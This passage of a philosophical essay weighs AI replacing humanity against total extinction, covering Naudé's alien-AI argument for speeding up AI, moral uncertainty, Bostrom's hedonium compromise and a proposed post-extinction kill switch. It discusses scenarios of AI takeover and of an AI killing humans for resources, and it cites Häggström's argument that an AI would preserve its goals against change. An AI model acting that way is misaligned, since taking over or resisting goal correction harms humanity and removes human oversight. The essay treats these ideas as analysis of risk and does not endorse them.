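The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion from those who want to delay AI. He offers what he calls a thought experiment, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There are so many planets that other civilisations almost certainly exist, and some may be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us.
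2. Civilisations that old have probably become superintelligent AIs.
3. Such an AI may destroy us because we could become a threat, or because it wants our resources.
4. We may need an AI of our own to detect it and defend ourselves.
5. Speeding up AI may therefore be a wise precaution.

In the third step, Naudé uses the Fermi paradox, drawing on the dark forest hypothesis. The hypothesis is named after a novel by Cixin Liu and resembles Adrian Kent's idea that civilisations hide for fear of attack. Naudé supports it with a simple game in which an alien civilisation hears a signal from Earth. If the alien civilisation strikes, Earth loses 1 and the aliens gain a little because they no longer have to fear us. If they reply or do nothing, both sides get zero, so their best move is to strike.

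No other answer is possible with these payoffs, because they include no benefit from contact and no cost of attacking. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's position to others. If that danger outweighed the gain in safety, the alien would do better to stay quiet. He also admits that AIs might not see each other as threats, and that we may be projecting human motives onto them.

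The first step is no safer, since Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial chance that we are alone despite the huge number of planets.

But even if the first four steps are all true, they support having an AI at some point, not having one sooner. Naudé cites Robin Hanson's estimate that we might meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance of it arriving during a ten-year delay would be one in 50 million. If the delay lowered the risk from our own AI by even a hundredth of a percentage point, that reduction would be 5,000 times the chance of an arrival during the delay. An extra decade of development also wouldn't help much against an opponent with a head start of millions of years.

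Some of Naudé's other advice conflicts with speeding up. He suggests staying quiet and not looking like a civilisation about to expand, but he also wants enough economic growth for us to spread through the galaxy. Among the weapons he fears is a broadcast computer program that would take over the systems of whoever downloaded it, and we could be more vulnerable to it if powerful computers ran everything.

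Naudé is willing to move faster towards a civilisation led by AI after humans, but an AI that had replaced us would defend only itself. Daily Maverick's *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much*, an opinion piece by Naudé, adds that if humans died out, an AI might bring them back by simulating everyone who had ever lived. This would be an advantage of replacement over total extinction if it were possible and the simulated people were really us. But the AI would also have to choose to do it, which is unlikely if it had killed us for our resources.

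### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Greaves and Ord propose weighting moral theories by their probability. To do this, we have to compare how much is at stake under each theory, and the answer can depend on how we make that comparison.

Suppose someone expects AI successors to have 1,000 units of happiness and 200 units of suffering, and counts total extinction as zero. They give 50% credence to the total view and 50% to a view on which suffering matters ten times as much as happiness. On the total view, replacement is worth 1,000 − 200 = 800. If a unit of happiness has the same value on both views, replacement is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 on the second view. But if a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, a unit of happiness is worth only a tenth as much on the second view, and replacement is worth 100 − 200 = −100.

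| What has the same value on both theories | Total view | Extra weight for suffering | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | 800 | −1,000 | −100 (extinction is better) |
| A unit of suffering | 800 | −100 | 350 (replacement is better) |

The forecast and the credences are the same in both rows, and neither theory settles which row to use.

If humanity survives, we might not have to make this choice. Suppose humanity survives, finds out which theory is true, and creates the successors only if the total view is true. Leaving aside the value of human lives in the meantime, this is worth 0.5 × 800 = 400 on either scale, which is better than both extinction and replacement.

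Total extinction would end that opportunity, because nobody would be left to think again. After replacement, humans would have no say, and although AIs could go on thinking about ethics, they might not change course. Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it would usually keep the old one. Häggström allows that this reasoning could fail if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey.

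The example favors survival too much in some respects. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, discuss putting off the decision about what to do with the universe, but note that philosophers have studied ethics for thousands of years without agreeing. Humanity might never learn which ethical theory is true, or might learn it and ignore it. It could die out while waiting, or could itself spread suffering through space. Anyone who thinks either outcome is likely has less reason to value the delay.

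### Leaving humanity a galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers an AI that acts on the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It might turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would all die. Bostrom would prefer a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans and animals and still has about a hundred billion other galaxies to turn into hedonium.

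In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) doubts that someone who chose this could claim to take morality seriously. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10²⁴ beings would live instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggests that defending it by pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. But he shares Bostrom's preference and isn't sure what he would do.

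On the total view he is right, because a loss is just as large when it is a small fraction of the total. But if people have rights, taking the galaxy is the act that resembles murder, because it would mean killing those who already live there, while leaving it to us would only mean not creating some happy beings. The compromise is also attractive to someone unsure which view is true, since it gives up about one part in a hundred billion of what the total view recommends and still lets humanity live.

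Baum and Owe defend a more general version, in which Earth and its surroundings remain for humans and other life while the rest of the accessible universe becomes as good as possible by some moral standard. They see it as a hedge too. If somebody told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled space with worthless smiley faces instead, life on Earth would survive, provided the AI respected the boundary. They also suggest leaving other inhabited planets alone, which would prevent some of the harm an expanding AI could do to aliens. They consider their case strong but not conclusive.

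These proposals show that anyone with enough control over an AI to choose between replacement and total extinction could probably choose human survival instead, since someone who could tell it what to do with a hundred billion galaxies could also tell it to spare one planet. Someone with no control over the AI couldn't choose any of these outcomes.

In some intermediate cases, people can't guarantee that an AI is safe but can influence what happens if it isn't. Suppose engineers could install a switch that permanently shut down all AI systems if humans disappeared. Someone who ranked total extinction above replacement would want the switch. Someone who ranked replacement higher might object, because the switch would turn replacement into extinction. But an AI that knew about the switch would have a reason not to kill us. If survival is worth 1, replacement 0.25 and extinction 0, and the chance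 of a takeover is 10% without the switch, the expected value of the future is 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. Someone with these values should want the switch if it lowers the chance of a takeover below 7.5%, even though they prefer replacement to extinction.
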